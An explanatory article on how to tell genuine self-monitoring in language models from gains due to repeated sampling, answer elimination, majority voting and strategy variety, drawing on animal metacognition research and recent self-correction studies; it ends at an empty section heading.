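# Telling genuine metacognition apart from strategy-diversification effects in language model experiments

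## What a claim of metacognition says about a language model

Metacognition is monitoring one's own thinking and using what one finds to control it. The psychologist John Flavell introduced the term in the 1970s for human learners, and since about 2023 researchers have also applied it to large language models. Many experiments report that these models improve after reflecting, avoid earlier mistakes, hold back when unsure, or describe their own internal states. Some of these results could arise without monitoring. A model may have had more attempts, or it may have benefited from strategy diversification, meaning that its attempts differed from one another but nothing assessed which was right. The wording of the question may also have revealed how hard it was.

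An invented case shows the difficulty. A user asks a model how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5 but not by both. The model answers 47. The user replies that this is wrong and asks the model to reflect on its mistake and try again. The model writes that it subtracted the six multiples of 15 only once, although it had counted them twice, and gives the correct answer, 41.

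The exchange shows only that the model can reach 41 under these conditions. The model may have found its own error, but there are other possible explanations. If it gives 41 in six runs out of ten anyway, a second try with no reflection would usually have succeeded too. The user, who already knew the answer, also ruled out 47. The request to reflect may have led to longer working, which can help with arithmetic whether or not the model examines its earlier attempt. Even the model's accurate diagnosis is weak evidence that it examined its own work, since training text contains many explanations of this slip and the model might diagnose it equally well in a stranger's solution.

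### How a model produces an answer

The rival explanations depend on how models generate text. Given the text so far, a model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In a process called sampling, a program picks one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the question and the tokens before it. Because the picks are random, the same question can lead to different working and a different answer, and one early choice, such as whether to subtract the overlap once or twice, can determine everything after it.

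Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program picks a token. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they sum to one. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at a temperature of 2. At temperature zero the program always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs of one prompt produce nearly identical outputs. But adding a failed attempt and a request to reflect to the prompt changes the probabilities, so it can produce a new answer even at temperature zero.

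Token probabilities measure how likely the model is to write a particular token. They are easy to mistake for confidence, but they can differ from how likely the answer is to be right. If a model divides its probability between "41" and "forty-one", each form has a lower probability than the answer they both express.

A retry loop is a program that asks a model a question repeatedly until the result meets some condition or the program reaches a set limit. Often the condition is that an attempt passes an external checker, which is any test of success outside the model, such as a unit test or an answer key. When a checker determines when to stop, extra attempts raise the score by chance alone. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no checker because the program samples several answers and keeps the most common one. If ten runs give 41 six times, 47 three times and 53 once, the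 vote returns 41, even though the model never assessed one run's answer in another.

### Monitoring and control

The standard vocabulary for metacognition comes from research on human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided cognitive processes into two levels. The object level carries out the task, such as learning a list of words, and the meta-level holds a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, and control is the flow in the other direction, which can start, continue or end an action. They compared monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Someone who only speaks learns nothing about the other end of the line, and control alone likewise yields no information about the object level. A system therefore needs monitoring as a separate component to control itself sensibly.

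A retry loop that makes a language model try again after every answer, right or wrong, exerts control without monitoring. In the invented case, the user did the most important monitoring by establishing that 47 was wrong. We still don't know whether the model found the fault in its own working and whether finding it shaped the new answer. A claim of metacognition requires both. Monitoring without control is also possible. Nelson and Narens describe a mechanism that, like a spy, has information about a system but no power over it.

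Monitoring can be inaccurate and still count as metacognition. In one experiment, students were told to aim for a perfect score on a coming test and studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they recalled 49 percent of the items. Nobody concludes from this that the students had no metacognition. Their judgements still had some connection with what they did, since in related work people spent longer on the items they had judged in advance to be harder. A similar standard is fair for a language model. Its assessments should carry some information about its own performance, and its behaviour should depend on them.

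Nelson and Narens also treated people's reports about their own minds as data to be explained, rather than taking them at face value, much as a student of optics examines a telescope to learn where its image is accurate and where it distorts. The model's sentence about the multiples of 15 should be treated the same way.

Papers on language models often use "metacognition" more loosely than this. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that authors often apply the word to any procedure in which a model reflects on an output and revises it, sometimes with outside feedback. The survey finds no agreed definition and reports mixed results. Some studies suggest reflective behaviour that resembles metacognition, while others conclude that models remain far from giving useful confidence judgements. Part of that disagreement is probably about the word,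 since a study that counts every successful revision as metacognition will find it where a study of confidence finds none.

### Doing a task well and knowing how well

High accuracy is not evidence that a model can monitor its own errors. A model could answer 95 of 100 questions correctly and be unable to tell which five are wrong, while another could answer 60 correctly and identify most of its 40 errors. The less accurate model is more useful for many purposes, because a person can check the answers it flags.

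Liu and colleagues define two measures that distinguish these abilities. Sensitivity is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and calibration is how well its stated confidence matches its actual rate of success. A model that states 80 percent confidence in every answer and gets 80 percent right has perfect calibration but no sensitivity.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) measured sensitivity through behaviour. Twenty models completed 524 items, and after each answer in the main tasks they had to choose whether to keep or withdraw it. The score is the share of wrong answers withdrawn minus the share of right answers withdrawn. A model that withdraws 12 of its 20 wrong answers (60%) and 8 of its 80 right ones (10%) scores 50 points. A model that keeps every answer or withdraws every answer scores zero.

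The ranking by this score was roughly the reverse of the accuracy ranking. GLM-5 came first in accuracy but ninth in sensitivity, with a score of 14.6 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 came ninth in accuracy and first in sensitivity, with 39.4. DeepSeek R1, which Cacioli left out of both rankings, answered almost everything correctly on four of the five main tasks and then withdrew more than 90 percent of its answers. Each figure comes from a single run per model, so small differences in rank mean little, but the gap between the two abilities is too wide for run-to-run variation to explain.

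Cacioli describes the models that kept nearly every answer as consistent with monitoring without control. Their behaviour is equally consistent with no monitoring, because a model that never acts on its assessments gives no behavioural evidence of having made them. A model could also get a positive score without any information about its own working, by withdrawing answers to questions that look difficult based on a surface cue such as topic or length.

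### The same problem in animals

Psychologists who study animals faced this problem decades earlier, with subjects they could not question. Their main tool was the opt-out test. A monkey sees a box of dots on a screen and earns food by correctly classifying it as sparse or dense, which is hard when the box is near the dividing line. The monkey can also skip to the next trial. An animal that monitors its own uncertainty should skip mostly the hard trials, and some monkeys did. A bottlenosed dolphin did the same in a similar test with tones, and its pattern of responses nearly matched that of human volunteers.

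The skips could also be explained without metacognition. In many experiments a skip earned a small food reward, so the animal might have skipped to get the food whenever neither of the other responses attracted it more. Where skips earned nothing, the animals usually still got feedback after each trial, and the boxes near the dividing line had often led to a lost reward and a time-out. A monkey could learn to avoid those boxes much as it would learn to avoid a food that had made it ill. Simulated observers that have only such learned attractions and aversions reproduce the skipping patterns almost exactly. Like the animals, they also do better on trials they choose to take than on trials they are forced to take, a result that many researchers had treated as a safeguard against such explanations.

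Researchers responded to the objections by improving their experiments. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) describes several of the changes. Some researchers held back all rewards and penalties until the end of a block of trials. Others tested whether skipping carried over to new tasks, or asked for the judgement before or after the trial so that skipping no longer competed with answering. The paper reports that, on this evidence, there is now a consensus that great apes and some macaques monitor and control some of their cognitive processes. It remains unclear whether capuchin monkeys do, and no single test rules out every other explanation.

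Researchers also tested the simpler explanations. In the tubes task, an ape looks for food hidden in one of several tubes, and may bend down and peer inside before choosing. Apes peer more when they have not seen where the food went. They may be registering their own ignorance, or they may fall back on peering when no one tube attracts them strongly, an explanation known as response competition. If response competition were the cause, a more attractive reward should strengthen the urge to grab and so reduce peering. When Josep Call tested this, the apes did more unnecessary peering, contrary to the prediction. Subias and colleagues remain cautious, because apes may simply enjoy looking at good food.

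### What Morgan's Canon licenses

The habit of looking for simpler explanations owes much to Morgan's Canon, which the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan published in 1894. It forbids explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it. Morgan also warned, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science records, that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth", though many readers take the canon as a rule in favour of simplicity. *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists* reproduces a passage from 1903 in which he added that the canon allows explanations by higher processes where there is independent evidence that the animal has them.

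So the canon justifies withholding a claim of metacognition while a plausible simpler account is untested, but it doesn't justify declaring that account true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* notes that researchers often mistakenly call "it was only association" the null hypothesis. The design of the experiment and the test statistic justify the privileged position of a statistical null hypothesis, but they don't justify favoring the associative explanation, so anyone who prefers it needs to give a reason. Heyes (2011), in *Simple Minds*, argues that associative learning should always be considered as an explanation but never accepted by default. Both explanations need enough detail to make different predictions, which then have to be tested by experiment. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, would drop the principle altogether.

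The canon has a more modest use that survives most of this criticism. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests applying it where there is already good evidence that the simple process operates in the species concerned. Language models meet that condition unusually well in one respect, because whoever runs the model sets the temperature and so knows that its answers vary at random. Resampling is therefore a plausible explanation for any gain after a retry, and its effect can be measured. If retrying without reflection raises a score by 5 points and retrying with reflection raises it by 15, resampling alone does not explain the larger gain.

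Other simple explanations are weaker at first. Saying that the model responded to a cue in the question explains nothing until someone names the cue and shows that it predicts the behaviour. Critics of simple explanations in ape research similarly complained that their opponents proposed a new learned rule for each new finding, always after the result was known.

### The experiments in question

Six families of experiment on language models raise these problems:

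- retry and reflection loops, in which a model fails, comments on the failure and tries again
- memories of failed strategies, which a program stores and shows to the model on later attempts
- prompts that ask for self-doubt, for instance by telling the model that its answer may be wrong
- tasks in which a model must avoid repeating an earlier answer that it cannot see
- tests of confidence and opting out, the nearest relatives of the monkey experiments
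- reports of internal states, in which a model describes something about its own processing

The main rival explanation for apparent metacognition depends on the kind of claim. For claims based on loops or stored memories, it is extra or more varied attempts. For claims about confidence, it is cues in the question. A control that rules out one of these explanations may therefore be useless against the other.

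Every family concerns function, meaning whether a model has information about its own processing or performance and whether that information changes what it does. Animal researchers also had to distinguish being uncertain from knowing that one is uncertain, a distinction Subias and colleagues trace to the psychologist Josef Perner. An animal may respond sensibly to its uncertainty without being aware of it, and so may a model that withdraws its wrong answers. These experiments do not address the separate question of whether any conscious experience accompanies the withdrawal.

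## How repeated and varied attempts raise scores without self-monitoring

Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of answering each question on a test correctly. If it gets a second try at every question it fails, it will score 84 percent, because the second try solves 60 percent of the remaining 40 percent, adding 24 points. An external checker has to pick out the failures, but the model doesn't need to know about the first try. Asking the same question again without mentioning the earlier attempt is called blind resampling.

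The 24-point gain depends on the model having the same chance of solving every question. If it always solves 60 percent of the questions and never solves the others, a second try adds nothing. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, so an experimenter has to measure the gain from blind resampling on the questions the experiment uses.

### Elimination

On a multiple-choice question, knowing that an answer was wrong helps even without knowing why. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of a set of four-option questions correctly, and a program replaces each wrong answer with a random choice from the other three options. This corrects a third of the wrong answers, which raises the score by 13.3 points to 73.3 percent. A second retry that avoids both failed options raises it to 86.7 percent, and a third to 100. On two-option questions, the first retry brings the score to 100 percent. On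 a question with an open answer, such as a number, ruling out one wrong answer adds almost nothing.

Guessing again among the remaining options can account for most of the gain in one well-known early result. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 review and revise its answers to CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge. They allowed up to two rounds of revision and used an answer key to stop once an answer was right. The score rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent. Two random guesses that never repeated an option would correct half of the missed answers and raise the score to 87.9 percent. Under the same procedure, GPT-4 rose from 82.0 to 85.5 percent, while random guesses would have raised its score to 91.0. Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 fell to 38.1 percent after one round because it also changed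 answers that had been right.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared retries with random elimination. They told five models, mostly from 2024, when an answer to a four-option mathematics question was incorrect and asked for a new one. A random choice among the other three options would correct 33.3 percent of the errors. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2 and GPT-4o 33.4, while Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected about 17 percent each. The leads over guessing are small. DeepSeek-R1's lead amounts to about three questions, because it had failed only about 37 of the 709. The two weakest models may have returned to their failed answers, which were still visible to them, or chosen another attractive wrong option.

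Even a clear lead over random guessing would not show that a model had found its mistake. Suppose a model gives the wrong option B a probability of 50 percent, the right option C 30 percent, and A and D 10 percent each. If B is removed and the other probabilities are rescaled, the model would correct its error 60 percent of the time by falling back on C, its second choice. A better baseline is to delete the failed option and ask the question again without mentioning the failure.

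### Voting

Suppose a program asks a model each two-option question three times and takes the majority answer. The model has a 60 percent chance of being right on every question, and its answers to the same question are independent. All three answers are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, since the wrong answer can come first, second or third. The vote is right in both cases, so it scores 64.8 percent on average. If the model had a 40 percent chance of being right, voting would lower its average score to 35.2 percent.

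*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) gives the accuracy gained by taking a majority vote of three answers as μ(1 − μ)(2μ − 1), where μ is the accuracy of a single answer. At 60 percent accuracy the gain is 4.8 points, but the formula holds only if every question is equally hard for the model. If the model always gets 60 percent of the questions right and always fails the rest, voting leaves the score at 60 percent. Voting can also lower the score. A model that always solves a third of the questions and has a 40 percent chance of solving each of the others also averages 60 percent, but a three-answer vote lowers its score to 56.8 percent, because the majority is right on only 35.2 percent of the harder questions.

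These cases differ in the correlation between answers, meaning how strongly success on one run of a question predicts success on another. The correlation is zero when all questions are equally hard, one when every result repeats exactly, and one third in the case where voting does harm. Liu proves that, at 60 percent accuracy, the correlation guarantees a gain from three votes only if it is below one sixth. An experimenter can estimate the correlation by asking each question twice. Three votes can change the score by at most half the share of questions on which exactly one of the two answers is right.

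Raising the temperature can be enough to make voting improve accuracy. When Liu asked Llama 3.1 8B whether pairs of questions were duplicates, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 made single answers less accurate, but the gain from voting over five answers rose from −0.06 to +2.57 points. Asking a model to reflect could have a similar effect if it made answers more random, so experiments should compare voting over reflective answers with voting over ordinary answers at several temperatures.

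### Two strategies

Variety can help even when the number of attempts stays the same. Suppose a solver has two strategies. On half the problems, strategy A solves 80 percent and strategy B solves 20 percent. On the other half, these rates are reversed. A single attempt with A solves 50 percent of all problems. The table shows the results of two attempts, assuming that attempts at the same problem are independent and that an external checker recognises a success.

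| Plan | Problems that suit A | Problems that suit B | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A again | 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% | 66% |
| A, then B | 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 84% | 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 84% | 84% |
| A, then the right strategy after a correct diagnosis | 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% | 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 84% | 90% |
| The right strategy both times | 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% | 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% | 96% |

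Repeating strategy A raises the score 16 points above that of a single attempt, and switching to strategy B instead adds another 18. Neither gain needs monitoring, since a program could diversify its strategies by alternating A and B without examining any attempt.

A solver that recognises the type of problem from the start and uses the right strategy twice scores 12 points higher than one that alternates blindly. It needs information about the problem to do this, but not necessarily about its own thinking. If problems that suit strategy A tend to contain the word "probability", the solver can choose well from that word alone.

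Monitoring has its clearest role after a failure, when the solver has to work out whether it chose the wrong strategy or made a slip with the right one. Even then, perfect diagnosis scores only 6 points higher than blind alternation. The gain is small because 80 percent of the problems that A fails to solve suit B, so switching is usually the right choice. A solver with perfect diagnosis would retry A on the other 20 percent, so a model that never repeats a failed strategy is behaving more like blind alternation than like a good diagnostician.

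### Separating variety from the number of attempts

Measuring the effect of variety in a real model requires holding the number of attempts fixed. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that judge proofs of olympiad-level problems, using human grades as the standard. Its varied method called a model 12 times, five times with a general grading prompt and once with each of seven specialised prompts, including one for checking whether the conditions of every theorem hold. The method accepted a proof if the model judged it correct in at least 8 of the 12 calls.

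The researchers compared this varied method with running the best single prompt 12 times, and with merging all the prompts into one long prompt and running that once. For both models in the comparison, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B, the varied method was more accurate than either alternative, and its verdicts changed less from run to run. The merged prompt did about as well as an ordinary one, so a longer list of things to check does not explain the gain. Neither does the number of calls, because the repeated prompt had just as many. The repeated prompt did worse even though the researchers chose its acceptance threshold after seeing the results, which gave it an advantage.

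Variety therefore probably accounts for most of the difference. Some of it may come from better prompts, because an automated search had selected the varied set for its accuracy on graded proofs. Running each specialised prompt 12 times would help settle this, but the method requires no self-assessment either way.

An earlier stage of the same work shows why the rule for combining attempts matters. Naik and colleagues used a different set of 12 prompts for finding errors in proofs. GPT-OSS-120B found the error marked in advance with at least one of these prompts in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, compared with 108 using the strictest prompt alone. But with individual prompts, the model also rejected up to 37.3 percent of correct proofs, so discarding every proof rejected under any prompt would remove many correct ones.

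### Why correlated errors limit the benefit

Varied attempts help most when they fail on different questions. If every attempt fails on the same questions, even a perfect checker has no right answer to select. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) states that, for a group of models, no method of voting or selection can score above the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly.

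A formula from survey statistics roughly estimates how many independent votes a set of correlated votes is equivalent to. For k voters whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the estimate is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine models that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would bring the estimate closer to a limit of 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

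The nine-model panel scored 72.0 percent and its best member 71.8. The formula does not predict accuracy, so Kohli simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent errors. Their majority scored about 94 percent. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. Shared difficulty explained little of the shortfall, at least when measured by how much human annotators disagreed about an item.

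Using different models does not guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. Choosing models for their differences can still help a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), majority voting gave more correct answers with groups chosen for diversity than with equally capable groups on nine of ten benchmarks, typically by about one per 100 questions.

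### Variety without a checker

The two-strategy solver loses its advantage when nothing identifies the successful attempt. If it tries A and B once each and picks one of the answers at random, it scores 50 percent, the same as A alone. Voting does not help on two-option questions. A vote among three attempts scores 50 percent with any mixture of A and B, because whatever the mixture gains on one half of the problems it loses on the other. Voting can help on open questions if the wrong answers differ from one another. Five attempts with each strategy would produce the right answer about five times in ten on every problem, which is enough to win the vote unless a single wrong answer appears just as often.

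Different models often give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so a perfect checker choosing among their answers could have reached that score. A majority vote of all 15 reached 84.3 percent, below the 90.5 percent of the best single model.

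Variety can also lower the quality of individual attempts. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) gave gpt-oss-120b 50 olympiad-level problems and took a vote over eight attempts at each. When all eight attempts used the same prompt, the model averaged 39.3 correct answers over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Three mixtures of four strategy prompts scored 40, 40 and 38, which is no detectable gain. The three alternative strategies scored 37, 39 and 36 when used alone, so any benefit from variety had to make up for weaker attempts. Nitarach concludes that more diversity made performance worse, but one run of each mixture is not enough to show that when scores vary this much between ordinary runs.

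*GuidedSampling* (2025), which steers a model towards different solution ideas, reports an average score of 35.9 percent under majority voting, compared with 32.8 percent for plain repeated sampling. The whole gain comes from one model on one coding test, where the score rose from 20.1 to 45.1 percent. Across the other seven combinations of model and test, the two methods are almost exactly level.

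Self-assessment might add something to repeated attempts if a model's own confidence could replace a checker in choosing among the answers. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) tested this in models that answer questions about images. Three runs of Qwen3.5-9B on a visual mathematics test scored between 80.9 and 81.7 percent. Smith and Ferrie then asked the model whether each answer was true and kept the answer with the best score. This reached 84.1 percent, compared with about 81.4 for picking a run at random. The selection clearly used some information about which answers were right, though that information could have come from visible features of the answers. The results also depended on the choice of models and dataset, and groups of different models sometimes did worse than their best member.

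### Predictions to write down in advance

Accuracy alone rarely separates these explanations, so an experiment should also record how often the model returns to a failed answer or strategy, how many tokens it generates, and how much more often it changes its wrong answers than its right ones. The token count matters because a reflective method may generate far more text, so it should be compared with plain repeated sampling that generates the same number of tokens.

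A model that changes its wrong answers more often than its right ones may not be monitoring itself, because blind resampling, in which the model never sees its first answer, produces the same pattern. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of answering each four-option question correctly, and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. A fresh answer will differ from a right first answer 20 percent of the time. It will differ from a wrong one 93.3 percent of the time, since the model usually moves to the right answer and sometimes to another wrong one. Wrong answers therefore change 4.7 times as often as right ones. Tao and colleagues found ratios of roughly 3 to 21 when models reviewed their own answers to mathematics questions. These ratios support monitoring only if they exceed the ratio from blind resampling of the same questions.

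The table gives the general predictions of each explanation. A particular experiment should replace the words with numbers wherever it can.

| Explanation | Repetition | Accuracy | Cost | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Same as in blind resampling | Rises with each attempt if a checker picks out successes | No gain over plain sampling at equal cost | Same as in blind resampling |
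| Elimination | The rejected answer disappears | Large gain with few options, almost none with open answers | Matches a fresh attempt with the failed option deleted | Follows the checker, including its mistakes |
| Variety | Falls after every failure, whatever its cause | Rises with a checker, and sometimes with a vote | Can beat identical attempts at equal cost, but not equally varied ones | No better than in unguided varied attempts |
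| Voting | Individual attempts still repeat errors | Rises where the right answer is the most common one | Each extra vote adds less as errors become more correlated | Changes answers that are in the minority, right or wrong |
| Surface cues | Depends on the question, not on the earlier attempt | Gain disappears when the cue no longer predicts difficulty or the right strategy | Needs no extra attempts | Cannot separate right from wrong answers to questions with the same cues |
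| Self-monitoring | Falls after a wrong strategy, less after a slip | Exceeds the gain from equally varied attempts | Gain survives comparison with varied attempts at equal cost | Exceeds blind resampling, even among questions with the same cues |

Several of these mechanisms can operate in the same experiment, so researchers usually have to estimate how much each contributes. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asks researchers to state exactly which question they are testing, keep answer-key information out of the correction process, and test any claim of better final answers against strong alternatives that use a similar amount of compute. Researchers should also write down what each explanation predicts before they see the data.

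Without predictions fixed in advance, almost any result can fit the explanation a researcher favours. In the two-strategy example, blind alternation should score 84 percent and perfect diagnosis 90. If a model scores 87, someone who favours variety can suppose that the strategies worked slightly better than expected, while someone who favours monitoring can suppose that the diagnosis was good but imperfect. Measuring each strategy's success rate beforehand on separate problems would fix the prediction for blind alternation and make it harder to fit both explanations to the same score.

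Committing in advance also guards against lucky runs. One prompt that Nitarach tried told the model to write code first. It scored 41 out of 50 and appeared to beat the 39.3 average, but two more runs with the same prompt scored 38 and 34.

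## Compare reflection with plain repeated sampling at equal cost

Reflective methods usually generate several times as much text as a single answer, so the baseline is a majority vote over enough plain samples to match their total number of generated tokens.

### Why early gains were hard to interpret

Two methods from 2023 became the standard examples of reflection. In Self-Refine, by Aman Madaan and colleagues, a model writes an answer, then criticises and revises it one or more times. In Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, a model that has failed writes a short comment on what went wrong and sees its comments when it tries again. Both papers reported clear gains.

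Huang and colleagues traced much of the gain from reflection to other causes. Reflexion's experiments used the correct answers to decide when to stop retrying, which protected right answers from revision on CommonSenseQA. GPT-3.5 started at 75.9 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Its score rose to 84.3 percent with that rule and fell to 74.7 percent after two rounds without it.

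Self-Refine had a different problem: on a constrained writing task, its feedback prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. With those prompts, correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the instructions into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8 and correction lowered that to 75.1.

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. On GSM8K, a debate that produced nine answers per question scored 83.0 percent, while a vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2 percent.

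*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to tokens. It tested seven methods with a budget of about 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, counting both input and output. Voting matched or beat the more elaborate methods in most cases. Reflexion beat voting only when it used an answer key to decide when to stop. But the paper used 100 questions from each dataset and gave no margins of error, so many of the differences could have been noise.

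### Building the comparison

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, repeated the test with a more exact procedure:

1. Run the reflective method on every question and count all the tokens the model generates, including critiques, verdicts and discarded drafts.
2. Ask the same model each question 16 times independently, at a temperature above zero, and record the length of each answer.
3. Draw a few of the 16 answers at random, take a majority vote, and record whether it is right and how many tokens those answers used. Repeat this 200 times for each number of answers, from 1 to 16.
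4. Plot average accuracy against average tokens. One pool of answers supplies the whole curve.
5. Read the curve at the reflective method's own average cost, drawing a straight line between neighbouring points, and subtract that accuracy from the method's score.
6. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling the questions many times, always keeping the two results for a question together. This pairing removes the noise that comes from some questions being hard for both methods.

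On GSM8K, a single sampled answer from Mirzaei's smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged 297 tokens and was right 70.1 percent of the time. A vote over 16 answers was right 80.9 percent of the time. Self-Refine scored 72.0 percent and generated 1,784 tokens per question, about as many as six sampled answers. That score is 1.9 points above a single answer but 6.3 points below the 78.3 percent that voting reaches with the same number of tokens (95 percent interval for the 6.3-point gap, 1.2 to 11.5).

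A pool of 16 answers is usually enough. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which introduced the voting method, recommends starting with 5 or 10 because accuracy soon levels off.

Counting only generated tokens favours reflection because it leaves out the long drafts that reflective methods make the model reread. Mirzaei found that, in the worst case for a method that picks among eight answers, the method's deficit grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points when the count included the text the model read.

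### Results for models of up to 7 billion parameters

Mirzaei tested seven methods: a single answer at temperature zero, a prompt to plan first, Self-Refine, Reflexion, a version of Reflexion that always retries, debate, and Best-of-N, in which the model picks the best of its own eight answers. None had access to the correct answers. The questions were 150 from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters ran all seven methods on both question sets, and a 7-billion-parameter model ran four, which makes 36 comparisons.

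No method was reliably better than voting at equal cost. Ten results were reliably worse after a correction for testing several methods on the same model and test, but only the two largest deficits remained reliable under a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons. The table shows the three methods in which the model always inspects its own output. They did worse than voting in all 18 of their comparisons, and asterisks mark the ten reliable deficits.

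| Model and test | Self-Refine | Forced Reflexion | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −6.3 | −5.0 | −7.7* |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | −6.3 | −9.0* | −8.1* |
| 3B, GSM8K | −4.7* | −5.3* | −4.9 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | −5.1 | −4.2 | −14.1* |
| 7B, GSM8K | −3.6* | −5.5* | −2.6 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | −6.3* | −10.1* | −2.4 |

Parts of the paper give lower totals (28 comparisons, six reliable losses and 12 comparisons involving self-inspection), which cover only the two smaller models. The 7B runs added eight, four and six, respectively. The paper also reports that the other methods fall below the curve in 14 of 20 comparisons, but its results give 12 of 18. The 14 of 20 figure comes from a different grouping that counts Best-of-N among the other methods.

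The pattern of 18 losses is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparisons share questions and baselines and Mirzaei chose this grouping after seeing results. The grouping also leaves out ordinary Reflexion, even though the model judges its own answers there too. Including it would make 20 losses in 22 comparisons.

Self-Refine lost mainly because it never improved on a single temperature-zero answer. Its score was the same to the decimal place in five of the six rows and 2.6 points lower in the sixth. Three rounds of criticism either left the answers unchanged or spoiled about as many as they fixed. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) also found little benefit from one to three rounds of refinement. The weakest model gained almost nothing, the strongest had little room to improve, and the models in between gained little for the extra tokens they used.

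Mirzaei cut off every output at 1,024 tokens, which exaggerated some of the losses by leaving some long solutions without a final answer. A vote can still produce an answer when a few attempts are unfinished, so the limit hurt voting less than methods that return a single attempt's answer. On the 109 MATH-500 questions for which the 7B model finished every attempt, Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. Best-of-N moved from 2.4 points below the curve to 2.7 above it, a statistically significant lead. Those questions are easier than average, so neither set of figures is clearly the right one.

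### Judging and counting the same eight answers

Best-of-N allows a cleaner test. The model writes eight answers, reads them all and picks the one it rates best. Mirzaei compared this pick with the most common answer among the same eight, so the two methods differed only in how they selected an answer. The last two columns show how often only one method was right.

| Model and test | Model picks | Votes counted | Questions where they differ | Only the pick was right | Only the vote was right |
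|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | 30 | 2 | 14 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | 55 | 2 | 19 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | 17 | 3 | 11 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | 48 | 1 | 27 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | 24 | 2 | 4 |

Majority voting beat the model's own choice among the answers by 5 to 17 points in the smaller models. At 7B the gaps were 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero, because the model's choice agreed with the majority more often. Where the two differed and one was right, the 7B model's choice was right in only 3 of 11 cases. That is too few to say much about its judgement, but there is no sign that it had become better than majority voting. The greater agreement is not evidence of better judgement either, since the model could see which answer appeared most often and may have chosen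 it for that reason.

The test also gave the model little chance to judge well. The prompt asked only for the number of the best solution, which left no room for written reasoning, and the smallest model picked the first solution about three-quarters of the time. Asking the model to check each solution separately might work better. Training might help too, since Mirzaei cites a study in which a model of about 7 billion parameters, trained to verify its own answers, beat voting.

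The design also applies to other methods that start from several answers. *Learning to Refine* (2025), for example, considers models that read several candidate answers and write a new one, and compares them with a baseline of voting over the same candidates.

### When reflection never starts

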